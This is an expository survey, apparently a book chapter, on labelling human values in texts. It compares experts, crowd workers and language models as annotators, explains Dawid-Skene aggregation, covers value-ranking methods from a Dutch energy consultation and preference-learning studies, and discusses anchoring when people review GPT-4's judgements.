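Once a value list exists, experts, briefly instructed annotators, crowd workers or language models can decide which of its values each text expresses. Researchers usually compare these labelers by having each label the same texts independently, then counting how often the labels match. The results are easy to misread because even careful people give the same sentence different labels.

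### Why readers disagree about one sentence

In *Agree to Disagree*, Ajda Pretnar Žagar explains why her colleagues on a University of Helsinki project labelled parliamentary speeches about AI so inconsistently, using a November 2017 speech by the British politician Kemi Badenoch as an example. Badenoch told Parliament that many members saw driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, and asked them to think of people who, like her, hate driving and could put the time to better use.

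Some values on the project's list are similar. Efficiency and convenience both fit Badenoch's wish to save time, so two people who understand her in the same way may still choose different labels. She also doesn't name a value, so readers have to infer one. Pretnar Žagar points out that independence could fit either side, meaning independence from AI for the members who like driving and independence through AI for those who don't.

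Annotators also differed over whose values to label. Someone who records every value in the passage, not just the speaker's, would add the autonomy and safety that matter to Badenoch's opponents. Finally, some annotators abstained more readily than others. One marked 7 of 20 texts "none", and another found values in most of those 7.

Annotators could label each text with up to three values from a list of 67, which allows 50,184 combinations. Agreement was poor on almost every measure. Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches, 20 in each language, had more than one annotator, so the exact agreement figures are unreliable.

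A shorter list of values does not solve the problem. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) had five people label 50 comments from the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation, one of the two consultations used to test Axies. The researchers grouped the labels into 20 values based on Schwartz's theory. Agreement on the values was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.014), though the annotators agreed much more on the topic of each comment (0.51).

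Researchers try to settle such questions in advance with a codebook, a set of written rules for annotators. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) includes guidelines under which a sentence that violates a value still expresses it, so "I never went to church" expresses tradition. Annotators record separately that its stance towards tradition is negative. Another team could reasonably count only support for a value. Both teams might then label with perfect consistency and still disagree about the sentence.

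### Coders, crowd workers and models on the same texts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each question. The three authors, all doctoral students, and 13 language models released between May 2024 and April 2026 labelled every text, while 165 crowd workers labelled 20 texts each. For each question, the students, models and crowd workers were given the same codebook. The students knew political science but did not practise with the codebooks or discuss hard cases, so they were closer to attentive coders than to trained ones.

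Agreement was measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On the seven questions where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven questions, alpha was 0.28 among the students and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between the students and those models. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

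People and models also had trouble with the same texts. On the questions with higher agreement, the models matched one student's label 89 per cent of the time when the other two students agreed, but only 66 per cent when they disagreed. To find out whether expertise would help, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists with doctorates, two for a question about climate security and three for one about fiscal policy. For each question, the experts labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least.

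| Who is compared | Agreement on texts where models agreed | Agreement on texts where models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 93% | 60% |
| Two student coders | 93% | 60% |
| Two models | 99% | 57% |
| Two crowd workers | 60% | 66% |
| An expert and a model | 90% | 56% |
| An expert and a crowd worker | 68% | 66% |

The experts' agreement on the difficult texts was not far above the 50 per cent that coin tosses would produce on a yes-or-no question. Their subject knowledge was not enough to settle what those texts meant. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only 20 difficult texts and neither climate security nor fiscal policy is a value.

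Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels should not automatically take precedence over a capable model's. Applying this to value labelling is partly an extrapolation, because only one of the 14 questions, whether a passage uses moral rhetoric, comes close to it. The students' alpha on that question was 0.46. One of the texts listed as ambiguous compares a health system to a highwire act from which families might fall. A reader could take this as concern for the families or as a colourful complaint about the government. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also helped write the codebooks, which may have made the instructions easier for models to follow. However, the main result held for the more capable models when Nakamura and colleagues used three codebooks by other researchers.

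*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) examines Schwartz's ten values. Two language models each assigned a value to 43,165 Russian texts and agreed on about a third of them. From that third, the researchers selected 1,000 texts, 100 for each value, favouring those with the highest scores. Twelve annotators read a short introduction to Schwartz's theory and could consult a guide with definitions and examples as they worked. Two annotators independently labelled each text, choosing exactly one value without seeing the models' label.

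Individual annotators chose the models' label 78.1 per cent of the time. At least one of the two annotators chose it for 95.0 per cent of the texts, and both did for 61.1 per cent. If two annotators each matched the models' labels 78.1 per cent of the time, independently of each other, at least one would match for 95.2 per cent of texts and both would match for 61.0 per cent. The 95.0 per cent figure is therefore higher than the individual rate only because each label had two chances to be matched.

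The two annotators chose the same value for 62.4 per cent of the texts. They both chose the models' label for 61.1 per cent and agreed on a different one for only 1.3 per cent, or 13 texts. When one annotator rejected the models' label, the other rarely chose the same alternative.

This is good evidence that the labels are plausible readings of these 1,000 texts, but the selection had already removed the two thirds of texts on which the models disagreed. The annotators also could not abstain, whereas one of the two models could answer that a text expressed no value and did so for 12 to 31 per cent of texts, depending on the value the other model had chosen. Some of the human disagreement that Pretnar Žagar describes could not appear under these rules.

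In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) used many more annotators, and texts closer to what people read every day. 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts from the social network X for how strongly they expressed each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers compared two people's ratings of a post using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when both rank the 19 values in the same order. The average was 0.20. The correlation can be low for posts that express little. If two people each see one faint value, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent.

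GPT-4o agreed with people even less than they agreed with each other, at 0.17. The researchers then trained it further on averaged ratings of the 600 posts with the most agreement in a sample of 1,000. This raised its agreement to 0.29, about the level that the average of eight or more other people would reach. The trained model agreed with a typical rater more than another rater did. Averaging removes many of the slips and quirks in individual ratings, so a model that imitates the average will tend to do this even if it understands the posts no better than the raters do.

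### Inferring a label when every annotator makes mistakes

Majority voting gives every annotator's label equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an alternative that estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together, without an answer key.

The procedure can start from majority votes as provisional labels. A program counts how often each annotator says yes when the label is yes, and how often they say yes when it is no. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to annotators with better records. The new labels change the records, so the program repeats both calculations until the results stabilize.

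In the recalculation, let π(k) be the share of all texts with label k. Let θⱼ(k, y) be the probability that annotator j answers y when the correct label is k. If yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer on text i, then

Probability that text i has label k ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, yᵢ₁) × θ₂(k, yᵢ₂) × …

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program divides the result for each label by the sum of the results for all labels, so the probabilities add up to 1.

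Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied a version of this method to moral foundations. For yes-or-no questions, their version starts by assuming that annotators are right 80 per cent of the time, an assumption the data soon outweigh. They estimate that the average human annotator misses about half of the texts that express a foundation and wrongly reports it in about a tenth of the others.

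Suppose annotators B and C have that record and A has a much better one. A says a comment from the resident who wants solar panels expresses thrift, and B and C say it doesn't. If 30 per cent of all comments express thrift, the calculation is as follows.

| | If the comment expresses thrift | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| A says yes | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B says no | 0.50 | 0.90 |
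| C says no | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.0675 | 0.0284 |

The probability of thrift is 0.0675 / (0.0675 + 0.0284), or about 70 per cent, so A's yes outweighs the noes from B and C. B and C miss thrift so often that their noes are weak evidence against it, while A rarely says yes when thrift is absent. If A were no better than the others, the probability would be about 40 per cent and the majority's answer would stand.

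The formula multiplies the annotators' probabilities, which is correct only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose B and C label every comment that mentions solar panels as sustainability. Among 200 comments, 100 mention panels, and 50 of those come from residents who want only a smaller bill. B and C label all 100 as sustainability, while A labels only the 50 that express that value. All three correctly do not apply the label to the other 100 comments.

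The majority vote labels all 100 panel comments as sustainability. Measured against these labels, B and C make no errors and A gets half wrong, so the program treats A, the only accurate annotator, as the careless one. Even if it allows for a 2 per cent error rate where it has found no errors, it calculates a probability of more than 99.9 per cent that the bill-conscious residents care about sustainability. Repeating the calculation does not help, because the wrong labels produce wrong error rates, which then produce the same wrong labels.

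Language models can share mistakes in the same way. When Chetvergov and colleagues tested 20 models on their 1,000 texts, half of the errors were cases where a model chose a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle, about twice the share expected by chance. Many errors also ran in one direction. The models labelled universalism as benevolence in 29.5 per cent of cases, but benevolence as universalism in only 2.9 per cent. They might label a resident who wants affordable energy for everyone as someone who cares about her neighbours. Adding more models to the panel would increase the program's confidence in that label.

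Skorski and Landowska used the method to compare people with three leading models of 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. They re-analysed more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 people had given to tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news articles. They added one model at a time as an extra annotator and estimated everyone's error rates. On average, the models missed 19.4 per cent of the texts that expressed a foundation, while people missed 52.7 per cent. The models wrongly reported a foundation in 16.1 per cent of cases, compared with 10.1 per cent for people. The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of error.

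The models ranked less well at judging whether a text had any moral content at all. On the Reddit comments, which six trained coders had labelled, two of the three models ranked near the bottom. Skorski and Landowska's summary that models "consistently" outperform people is therefore too strong.

The method also lets a model partly influence the labels used to score it. The news passages have only about 1.3 human labels each, so a model that labels every passage supplies much of the evidence for the correct label. The models' lead over people was largest on these passages, which crowd workers had labelled. Trained annotators had labelled the tweets and Reddit comments, so weaker human labels may explain part of that lead.

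### Whether disagreement is error or information

Content analysts have traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as error. They train annotators, let them practise and discuss discrepancies, and then merge the remaining differences into one label per text. They argue that annotators misread, get tired and forget definitions, so keeping every label also keeps their mistakes. Other researchers, who call their approach perspectivism, want to keep the individual labels. They argue that a text can support several readings and that a majority vote discards the less common ones.

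*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a public dataset, an argument that a multi-party political system would bring new ideas. One annotator chose universalism, because such a system can give everyone equal opportunities. Another chose achievement and personal security, because it might solve problems better and so make citizens safer. Both explanations make sense, and it is not obvious that further training would show either to be a mistake.

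The researchers trained programs to predict which arguments would divide annotators. They used labels for eight values from the four annotators who had labeled the most arguments in common. One approach predicted each person's labels and looked for differences between them. The other predicted disagreement directly from the text. Both were scored by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. The direct approach scored up to 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guesses. Predicting each person's labels scored at most 0.36, which is worse than guessing. A program can apparently learn that an argument will divide readers without learning how any particular reader will interpret it. Such a program could flag comments that need more annotators.

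But predictable disagreement can come from mistakes on long or badly written arguments as well as from several valid readings. Homayounirad and colleagues counted an argument as subjective if even one annotator differed from the others. If four annotators each independently mislabelled 5 per cent of arguments with only one sensible reading, at least one annotator would be wrong on nearly a fifth of them. The researchers acknowledge that noise can confound their measure of subjectivity.

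*EAVIT*, by Zhu, Xie and colleagues, combined a small trained model with GPT-4o and reached an F1 of 0.69 against merged labels on the same dataset. Because merged labels give only one answer per argument, nobody can tell from the score how many of the supposed errors were misreadings and how many were readings that some annotators shared.

Epstein and colleagues have better evidence that some disagreement is systematic. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. Random slips would not produce this pattern. They also built a personalised model that used each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions, chosen because people had disagreed about them in an earlier test. Its correlation with individual ratings was 0.33, a small but real improvement over 0.29 for the model that predicted the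 average.

Dobrinoiu and colleagues found something similar on the energy comments. They gave a small language model an annotator's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for a comment, along with that person's labels for nine similar comments. The average F1 for predicting the person's value labels rose from 0.22 to 0.35. The result is early, since the study had only five annotators and 50 comments, but it suggests that each person read comments in a somewhat consistent way.

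A rater can read texts consistently and still be wrong about the writer. If a rater who prizes achievement sees it everywhere, a personalised model can learn to predict those ratings without learning anything about the people who wrote the posts. Whether that matters depends on what the labels are for. A company that wants to show users posts they will experience as caring or fair needs labels that capture how each user reads them. But if a municipality wants to know why a resident supports a subsidy, the labels have to capture her own reasons. Her comment may support two readings, but that doesn't mean she holds both values.

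Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, so neither camp has to force a label onto every text. Suppose 30 of 100 comments clearly express thrift, 50 clearly don't, and 20 could go either way. The share expressing thrift then lies between 30 and 50 per cent. A range is less satisfying than a single number, and it becomes useless if most comments are ambiguous. It also reflects only the doubts that somebody has noticed. If every annotator misreads a comment in the same way, the comment will look clear and the range will be too narrow.

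### What training changes

Better instructions can raise agreement considerably. For one question, whether a foreign policy text concerns an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with sharper definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new rules and were relabelling the same texts, so they may have shared an understanding that went beyond the written rules. However, most of the recent models also agreed more with the three researchers under the new codebook, and those models had only the written rules. Two weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

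A few minutes of training may not be enough. Epstein's raters practised on four invented posts and then had to label at least two of four test posts correctly. After this training, their average correlation was 0.20. Because the test was so easy to pass, this result is weak evidence of what weeks of practice would achieve.

Longer training may make annotators more cautious about labelling values. Skorski and Landowska estimate that trained annotators wrongly reported a moral foundation in roughly 6 to 9 per cent of cases, compared with about 15 per cent for crowd workers. The difference in missed foundations was smaller, at about half of cases for trained annotators and 58 per cent for crowd workers. The two groups labelled different kinds of text, so training may not be the cause. But the guidelines for the tweets instruct annotators to avoid "unfounded speculation about authorial intent".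 Annotators who follow this instruction will leave many implicit values unlabelled, and the statistical method may count these as misses if other annotators or the model are less cautious.

One post in the study asks whether the French president, Emmanuel Macron, should dispose of the Algerian dictator, and complains that France did little to support the uprisings of 2010 to 2012. No human annotator found moral language in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 reported care, fairness and authority. Skorski and Landowska treat this as a case that people missed, though the writer might care about Algerians or might just dislike Macron. An outside expert sided with the models on most of the posts checked, but they had selected posts where the models found more moral language than people did, so the check could not show what the models had missed. The expert also had no more access to the writers' motives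 than the annotators had.

Training mainly brings annotators closer to the codebook, which is valuable when the codebook accurately describes the concept being measured. But annotators can also easily agree by following a bad rule. Nakamura and colleagues note that anyone can replicate a keyword count, though the count usually misses part of the concept.

Sensible codebooks can lead to different labels for the same text. For example, one resident wrote that solar panels pay for themselves in eight years. Trained annotators told to record only the values a writer states would leave her comment unlabelled, while those told to record the most likely motive would probably choose thrift. Either group could reach high agreement without learning her actual motive.

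## Estimating one person's priorities and asking that person about conflicts

Labels show which values a comment expresses, but not how the person ranks them. If a resident mentions both her energy bill and the view over the lake, an annotator can label two values but can't tell which she would give up first. Her choices between policies can help, because backing one usually means giving up some of another.

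In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used both people's choices and their written explanations to rank each person's values. Their data came from the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation, one of the two that the Axies annotators had worked on. Its 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options. They could then explain each option they had given points to, and 876 wrote at least one explanation. Four annotators labelled these explanations with 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone clearly takes charge), cooperation, and self-determination (residents make their own decisions about energy).

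### From points to a ranking

Points show which options a participant likes, so the method uses a *value-option matrix*, or VO, to link options to values. The matrix has one row for each value and one column for each option. A cell contains 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 if it isn't. Every participant starts with the same matrix, which counts a value as relevant to an option if the annotators found it in at least 20 explanations of that option. One person's first estimate therefore depends partly on what other people wrote.

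If C is the column of points that a participant gave to the options, the scores of her values are

U = VO × C

A value's score is the total points a participant gave to the options for which that value is relevant. In the paper's example, one participant gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points.

| Value | Municipality takes the lead (10) | Residents do it themselves (20) | Market decides (30) | Large sites in a few places (20) | Energy storage (0) | Major energy supplier (20) | Score |
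|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Cooperation, for example, scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. The participant's estimated ranking is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, and self-determination.

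The table also shows how little the points can reveal about a person's priorities. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six options, so it scores 100 for every participant and comes first or ties for first. Someone who gives all her points to the option in which residents do it themselves scores 100 on all five values, although she seems to care more about self-determination than about leadership. The annotators found self-determination in 305 explanations of that option and leadership in only 40, but the matrix records both as 1.

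### When the reasons don't match the choices

Suppose the participant explains only the 30 points she gave to the market, writing that energy companies will get things moving while the council is still debating. Leadership is the only value she mentions, yet it ranks fourth based on her points.

Liscio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by giving a participant's reasons priority over her choices. When she explains an option with one value, they find the values that rank higher but that she never mentions, and set their cells for that option to 0. Here, cost-effectiveness and cooperation rank above leadership, so both lose the 30 points from the market option. Nature and landscape also ranks above leadership, but its cell for that option is already 0.

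| Value | Score from points alone | Score after applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Leadership moves up one place, to third, behind two values that the participant never mentioned. The rule only takes points away, so it is weaker than its name suggests. If she had explained the market option with self-determination, which the shared matrix doesn't link to that option, self-determination would have stayed at 30. According to the paper's text, the rule doesn't lower any value that the participant mentions in another explanation, but the printed pseudocode has no such check.

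The paper compares this rule with four other methods. One uses only the points, as in the first table. Another ignores the points and counts how often a participant mentions each value. A third uses her explanations only to break ties. The fourth looks for conflicts between explanations. If she explains the municipality option with leadership and the residents option with self-determination, the method treats each value as irrelevant to the other option. Liscio and colleagues also combined the three methods that use both points and explanations, applying the conflict method first, this rule second and the tie-breaking method last.

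### Whether stated reasons deserve priority

The rule rests on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. He holds that valuing something differs from wanting it. A person can value a colleague's leadership skills, for example, without wanting them for herself. He describes valuing as "deliberatively consequential", meaning that someone who values a thing sees it as a source of reasons for action and takes it into account when making relevant decisions. If she values privacy, she will consider how a proposal affects it. Liscio and colleagues infer that if a participant divided her points by deliberating about her values, those values should appear in her explanations.

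This inference goes further than Scheffler's account. He describes what people weigh while they are deciding, but the participants wrote their explanations after dividing their points. A participant may have weighed four values and written only about the one she thought the municipality was most likely to overlook. Her mentioning leadership is evidence that it counted in her decision, but not that it counted more than cost.

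Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people make moral judgements mainly by intuition and usually reason afterwards. If so, there is a more basic doubt about people's explanations, because some will be rationalisations, respectable reasons that people find for choices they have already made. For example, a resident may back energy storage because she expects it to be cheap, but write that it spares the landscape because that sounds less selfish. The rule may then remove the link between storage and cost-effectiveness, which was her actual motive. The rule is most harmful when people are embarrassed by their reasons.

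Liscio and colleagues mention Haidt's view in a footnote and reply that they are not trying to model how individuals make moral decisions. They treat valuing as a deliberative process in order to support and legitimise public participation. This is a sensible defence for a consultation, since a municipality can only respond to the reasons people give it. Dividing 100 points among six energy policies probably also involves more deliberation than a snap moral judgement. But under this defence, the ranking describes the values a participant is prepared to argue from, which may not be the ones that led to her choices.

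Rationalisation is only one possible cause of a conflict. The software may have mislabelled the explanation, or the shared matrix may not fit this participant, who sees a connection between the market and leadership that few others see. She may also have acted against her own priorities, which psychologists call the value-action gap. Because the rule treats every conflict as an error in the matrix, Liscio and colleagues propose asking the participant. If the label is wrong, she can correct it. Otherwise, an AI agent can help her reflect on the conflict and let her change her points or add to her explanation.

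### How outside judges rated the estimates

To evaluate the rankings, Liscio and colleagues recruited two people who knew about values and this consultation. The evaluators read a participant's points and explanations and compared two values at a time. For each pair, they could say that the participant ranked one higher, that she ranked both equally, or that they didn't know. Nobody told them how the estimation methods worked.

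Of the evaluators' 1,047 judgements, 281 (27 per cent) were "I do not know". The evaluators had read the same points and explanations that the methods used, so this evidence often seems too limited to rank two values. Both evaluators gave an answer on 269 comparisons and agreed on only 122 of them (45 per cent, Cohen's kappa of 0.247).

On those 122 comparisons, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the method that used only points. The rule that reasons outrank choices also beat the points-only method, while the method that looks for conflicts between explanations did slightly worse. Counting mentions alone worked nearly as well as the combined method, so the points added little.

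The improvement over points alone is large, but that baseline is weak because it puts cost-effectiveness first for everyone. The evaluators also judged only values on which the methods' rankings diverged, so the ratio would be smaller across all pairs of values. A more serious problem is that the evaluators had read the explanations. If they assumed, as most readers would, that a participant who writes about leadership cares about leadership, they were applying much the same premise as the rule. Their agreement with the rule can't show whether that premise is true, and the same rationalisations would have misled them.

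The premise matters a lot because a municipality would get conflicting advice from the methods. Leadership comes last in the average ranking from points alone, though not significantly behind self-determination, and first in the average ranking from explanations alone. In the combined method's ranking it comes fourth, not significantly different from the values ranked third and fifth.

### Whom to question first

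A municipality can't question every participant, and people may drop out if a consultation takes too much effort. Liscio and colleagues therefore propose a form of active learning that chooses people instead of texts. For each participant, the software makes one ranking from her points and another from the values it detects in her explanations. It first questions the people whose two rankings differ most, asking whether it has labelled their explanations correctly. Their answers become training data for the text classifier, so they can also improve the estimates for people it hasn't questioned.

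The software measures the difference between the two rankings by their *Kemeny distance*:

d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |x(C)ⱼₖ − x(M)ⱼₖ|

Here x(C)ⱼₖ describes the ranking from choices and x(M)ⱼₖ the ranking from explanations. Each x is 1 if its ranking puts value j above value k, −1 if it puts j below k, and 0 if the two are tied. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts every pair of values twice. A pair that the two rankings put in opposite order adds 2 to the distance, and a pair tied in only one ranking adds 1. With five values, the largest possible distance is 20.

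The participant who mentions only leadership has a distance of 12. In the ranking from her explanation, leadership is above cost-effectiveness, cooperation, and nature and landscape, but in the ranking from her points it is below all three. These three reversed pairs add 6. The four values she doesn't mention are tied in the ranking from her explanation but not in the ranking from her points, so the six pairs they form add another 6. Leadership is above self-determination in both rankings, so that pair adds nothing.

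Half of her distance therefore comes from what she left out. A participant whose points produce no ties and whose explanations mention none of the five values has a distance of 10. One whose explanations rank all five values but reverse four pairs has a distance of 8. The software would question the first participant before the second, although only the second has contradicted herself.

Liscio and colleagues tested the strategy without contacting any participants. When the software chose someone to question, a program looked up the labels that the four annotators had already assigned to that person's explanations and treated them as the person's answers. The test therefore assumed that every participant would have agreed with the annotators. It can't show whether people think those labels describe them or accept them just because the software suggested them. It also can't show whether anyone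 would have changed their points after learning of a conflict.

The simulation began with the labels for 10 per cent of the available participants and then added 39 people, or 5 per cent, each round. For comparison, Liscio and colleagues also ran it with randomly chosen participants and with uncertainty sampling, which picked the 145 explanations whose labels the classifier was least sure of. They repeated each version on ten splits of the data.

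The three versions performed about equally well. In each, the classifier came close to its best score, an F1 of 0.64, after training on roughly 30 per cent of the explanations. The estimated rankings improved at a similar pace. With about 15 per cent of the explanations, uncertainty sampling produced slightly worse rankings than the two versions that chose people, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

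Liscio and colleagues suggest two reasons for this result. Good rankings depend mainly on correct labels, and with such a small dataset the classifier learned to label about equally well regardless of which explanations it saw first. The distance may also be a poor way to choose whom to question. Even with the annotators' labels, participants had an average distance of 8.0 between their two rankings, so a large distance was not unusual. The strategy also kept choosing people who had written fewer explanations than average, as expected from how the distance counts ties. These people supply less training data, and what they supply may be unrepresentative. Counting only reversed pairs would avoid treating a lack of explanations as a contradiction, but Liscio and colleagues didn't test this.

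Success was also measured indirectly, against target rankings from a classifier trained on all the data. These rankings were an average distance of 1.88 from the rankings based on the annotators' labels. A strategy could therefore score well by quickly reproducing the method's own final estimates, even if those did not match what participants valued.

### Learning weights from comparisons and behaviour

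A value-option matrix can record that two policies affect the landscape, but not that one affects it far more. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give each option a numerical score for how well it serves each value, and represent a person's priorities as weights instead of a ranking. In their example, a driver chooses between two routes.

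| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| By highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, and the city route is more efficient. She still prefers the highway, because the fuel it saves makes up for the extra time. An analyst who assumed that people always follow their most important value would misread her choice. However, the weights depend on the units. If the researchers measured time in minutes instead of hours, the same weights would describe a driver who trades time against fuel differently.

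The method learns route scores and value weights separately. People first compare pairs of routes on one value at a time, saying, for example, how much more sustainable one route is than the other, and a neural network learns to score routes from these comparisons. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the weights that would make a driver's observed routes the best ones. As usual with inverse reinforcement learning, the weakness of this step is that it assumes the driver chooses well and that different weights would lead to different behaviour.

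Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested only simulated agents: firefighters who weigh professionalism against saving lives whatever the consequences, and drivers on part of Shanghai's road network who weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. A program generated every comparison from scores the researchers already knew, with 10,000 pairs of action sequences per value for the firefighters and 7,000 for the drivers. For the second step, the algorithm used the agents' complete decision rules, which nobody could obtain from a real person, instead of a sample of their behaviour.

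The tests measured how well the method recovered the weights the researchers had built in. For the firefighters, the learned weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones and predicted more than 99 per cent of preferences between random pairs of action sequences. The learned model of the drivers reproduced their routes perfectly, but some of its weights were wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads in the simulation also use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry takes the same routes as one who cares somewhat about the environment. More observations on the same roads would not distinguish these two drivers, but asking a driver why she chose a route might, if she answered accurately.

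Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use only agents' comparisons between pairs of action sequences. Each agent reports which sequence better serves a particular value and which it prefers overall. The algorithm groups agents with similar preferences and learns one set of weights for each group. During learning, agents compare new sequences generated by the current model, so that the compared sequences come to resemble the behaviour the algorithm is meant to predict.

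These agents were also simulated. The 15 firefighters had five value systems among them, and the 28 drivers had 14. The researchers measured how often the weights of an agent's group correctly predicted the agent's preference in comparisons held back from the initial training data. The average was 96.8 per cent for the firefighters and 90.8 per cent for the drivers, compared with 92.2 and 89.0 per cent for an existing algorithm. The method found four or five groups of firefighters but only four to six groups of drivers, so many drivers shared weights with agents whose priorities differed from theirs. That may be fine for summarising a society, but it is a drawback when describing one person.

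The method also requires many answers. Each simulated firefighter supplied 300 comparisons for the initial training data, and each driver 400, before any further questions. Few residents would answer that many questions about energy policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will need fewer.

An earlier version of the method did use people's choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) analysed a Swiss survey in which 388 rail travellers each made nine choices between two routes. The travellers said nothing about values. The researchers assumed that time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort had guided the choices, and used travel times, fares, changes of train and the intervals between trains to work out which route served each value better.

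A single set of weights, almost entirely on comfort, reproduced 80.7 per cent of an average traveller's choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that their definition of comfort was partly responsible. They called a route more comfortable only if it had both fewer changes and shorter intervals between trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where neither route was better on both counts, the definition did not constrain the model's comfort scores, so those scores may partly have reflected whatever predicted the choices. A similar network trained only to predict choices, without the value definitions, reproduced 96.4 per cent of them, but its scores for the three values agreed with the definitions about half the time or less.

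With three sets of weights, the figure rose from 80.7 to 84.5 per cent. About 262 travellers fell into a group that favoured comfort, 88 into one that mostly favoured time, and 38 into one that favoured low cost. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group, compared with 9 per cent of the whole sample, and shoppers made up 16 per cent of the cost group, compared with 8 per cent overall. The model had no information about trip purpose, so these patterns are some independent evidence that the groups reflect real differences between travellers. But the differences may be between trips more than between people. Employers often pay for business travel, and a traveller who buys the fastest connection for work may well look for the cheapest one when she pays for her own ticket.

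## What happens when people review a model's value judgements

A language model can read the resident's comment about solar panels, propose that she values sustainability and give a reason within seconds. Many research teams therefore let a model make the first judgement and ask a person to accept, question or reject it. Unlike someone labelling independently, the reviewer sees the model's answer before forming their own.

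That answer can anchor her, an effect that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The model's reason can also persuade her. If the reason given is that solar panels cut emissions, she may accept sustainability because the claim is true, even though it isn't evidence of what this resident wanted. If she had read only the comment about payback time, she might have chosen thrift.

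### Questioning GPT-4 about 1,200 interfaces

In *Toward explaining value concerns in software artifacts*, Mougouei, Pham and colleagues (2026) had people question GPT-4's value judgements and argue with it. The researchers were looking for *value concerns*, which are conditions in software that might violate its users' values. They used the documentation of 1,200 application programming interfaces, ready-made components from which programmers build Android and iPhone apps. GPT-4 had to work out how a component might harm something that app users value, not what a particular user values.

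For each interface, GPT-4 could list up to three concerns based on Schwartz's values. Each explanation had to be factual (traceable to the documentation), plausible and specific. One example in the instructions was a component that gives feedback only through colours. It violates equality, part of universalism, because it neglects users with visual impairments.

Seven evaluators, who were also authors of the study, reviewed the concerns. They had degrees in software engineering or related fields, had developed software, and had studied Schwartz's theory for the task. An evaluator read the documentation and GPT-4's explanation, then either accepted the concern or asked for clarification. After the clarification, she could accept the concern, remain undecided, or send GPT-4 a counterargument. This debate ended when she accepted the concern, when GPT-4 retracted it, or when neither changed position.

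The evaluators accepted 364 of the concerns, or 82 per cent, which implies that GPT-4 had proposed about 442. They remained undecided on 14 per cent and rejected 2.4 per cent, and GPT-4 retracted 1.3 per cent, or about 6. Nearly 44 per cent of the acceptances, about 160, came only after clarification or debate, so evaluators dropped their doubts far more often than GPT-4 retracted a concern.

Some of those 160 changes of mind were probably justified, since a clarification can point to a sentence in the documentation that the evaluator had missed. But the procedure could only change minds in favor of a concern. When an evaluator doubted a concern, GPT-4 produced more arguments for it, but when she accepted one, the review ended without anyone checking whether she had accepted it too easily.

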